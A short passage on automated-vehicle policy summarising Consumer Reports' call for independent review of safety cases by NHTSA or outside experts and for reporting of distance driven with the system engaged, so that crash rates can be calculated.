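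Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, wants any American safety-case rule to include an independent assessment, either by NHTSA or by outside experts. It warns that safety cases could otherwise become "unreviewed self-attestations", with the manufacturer alone deciding whether its system is safe enough. It also wants companies to report the distance driven with the system engaged, which is needed to calculate a crash rate.
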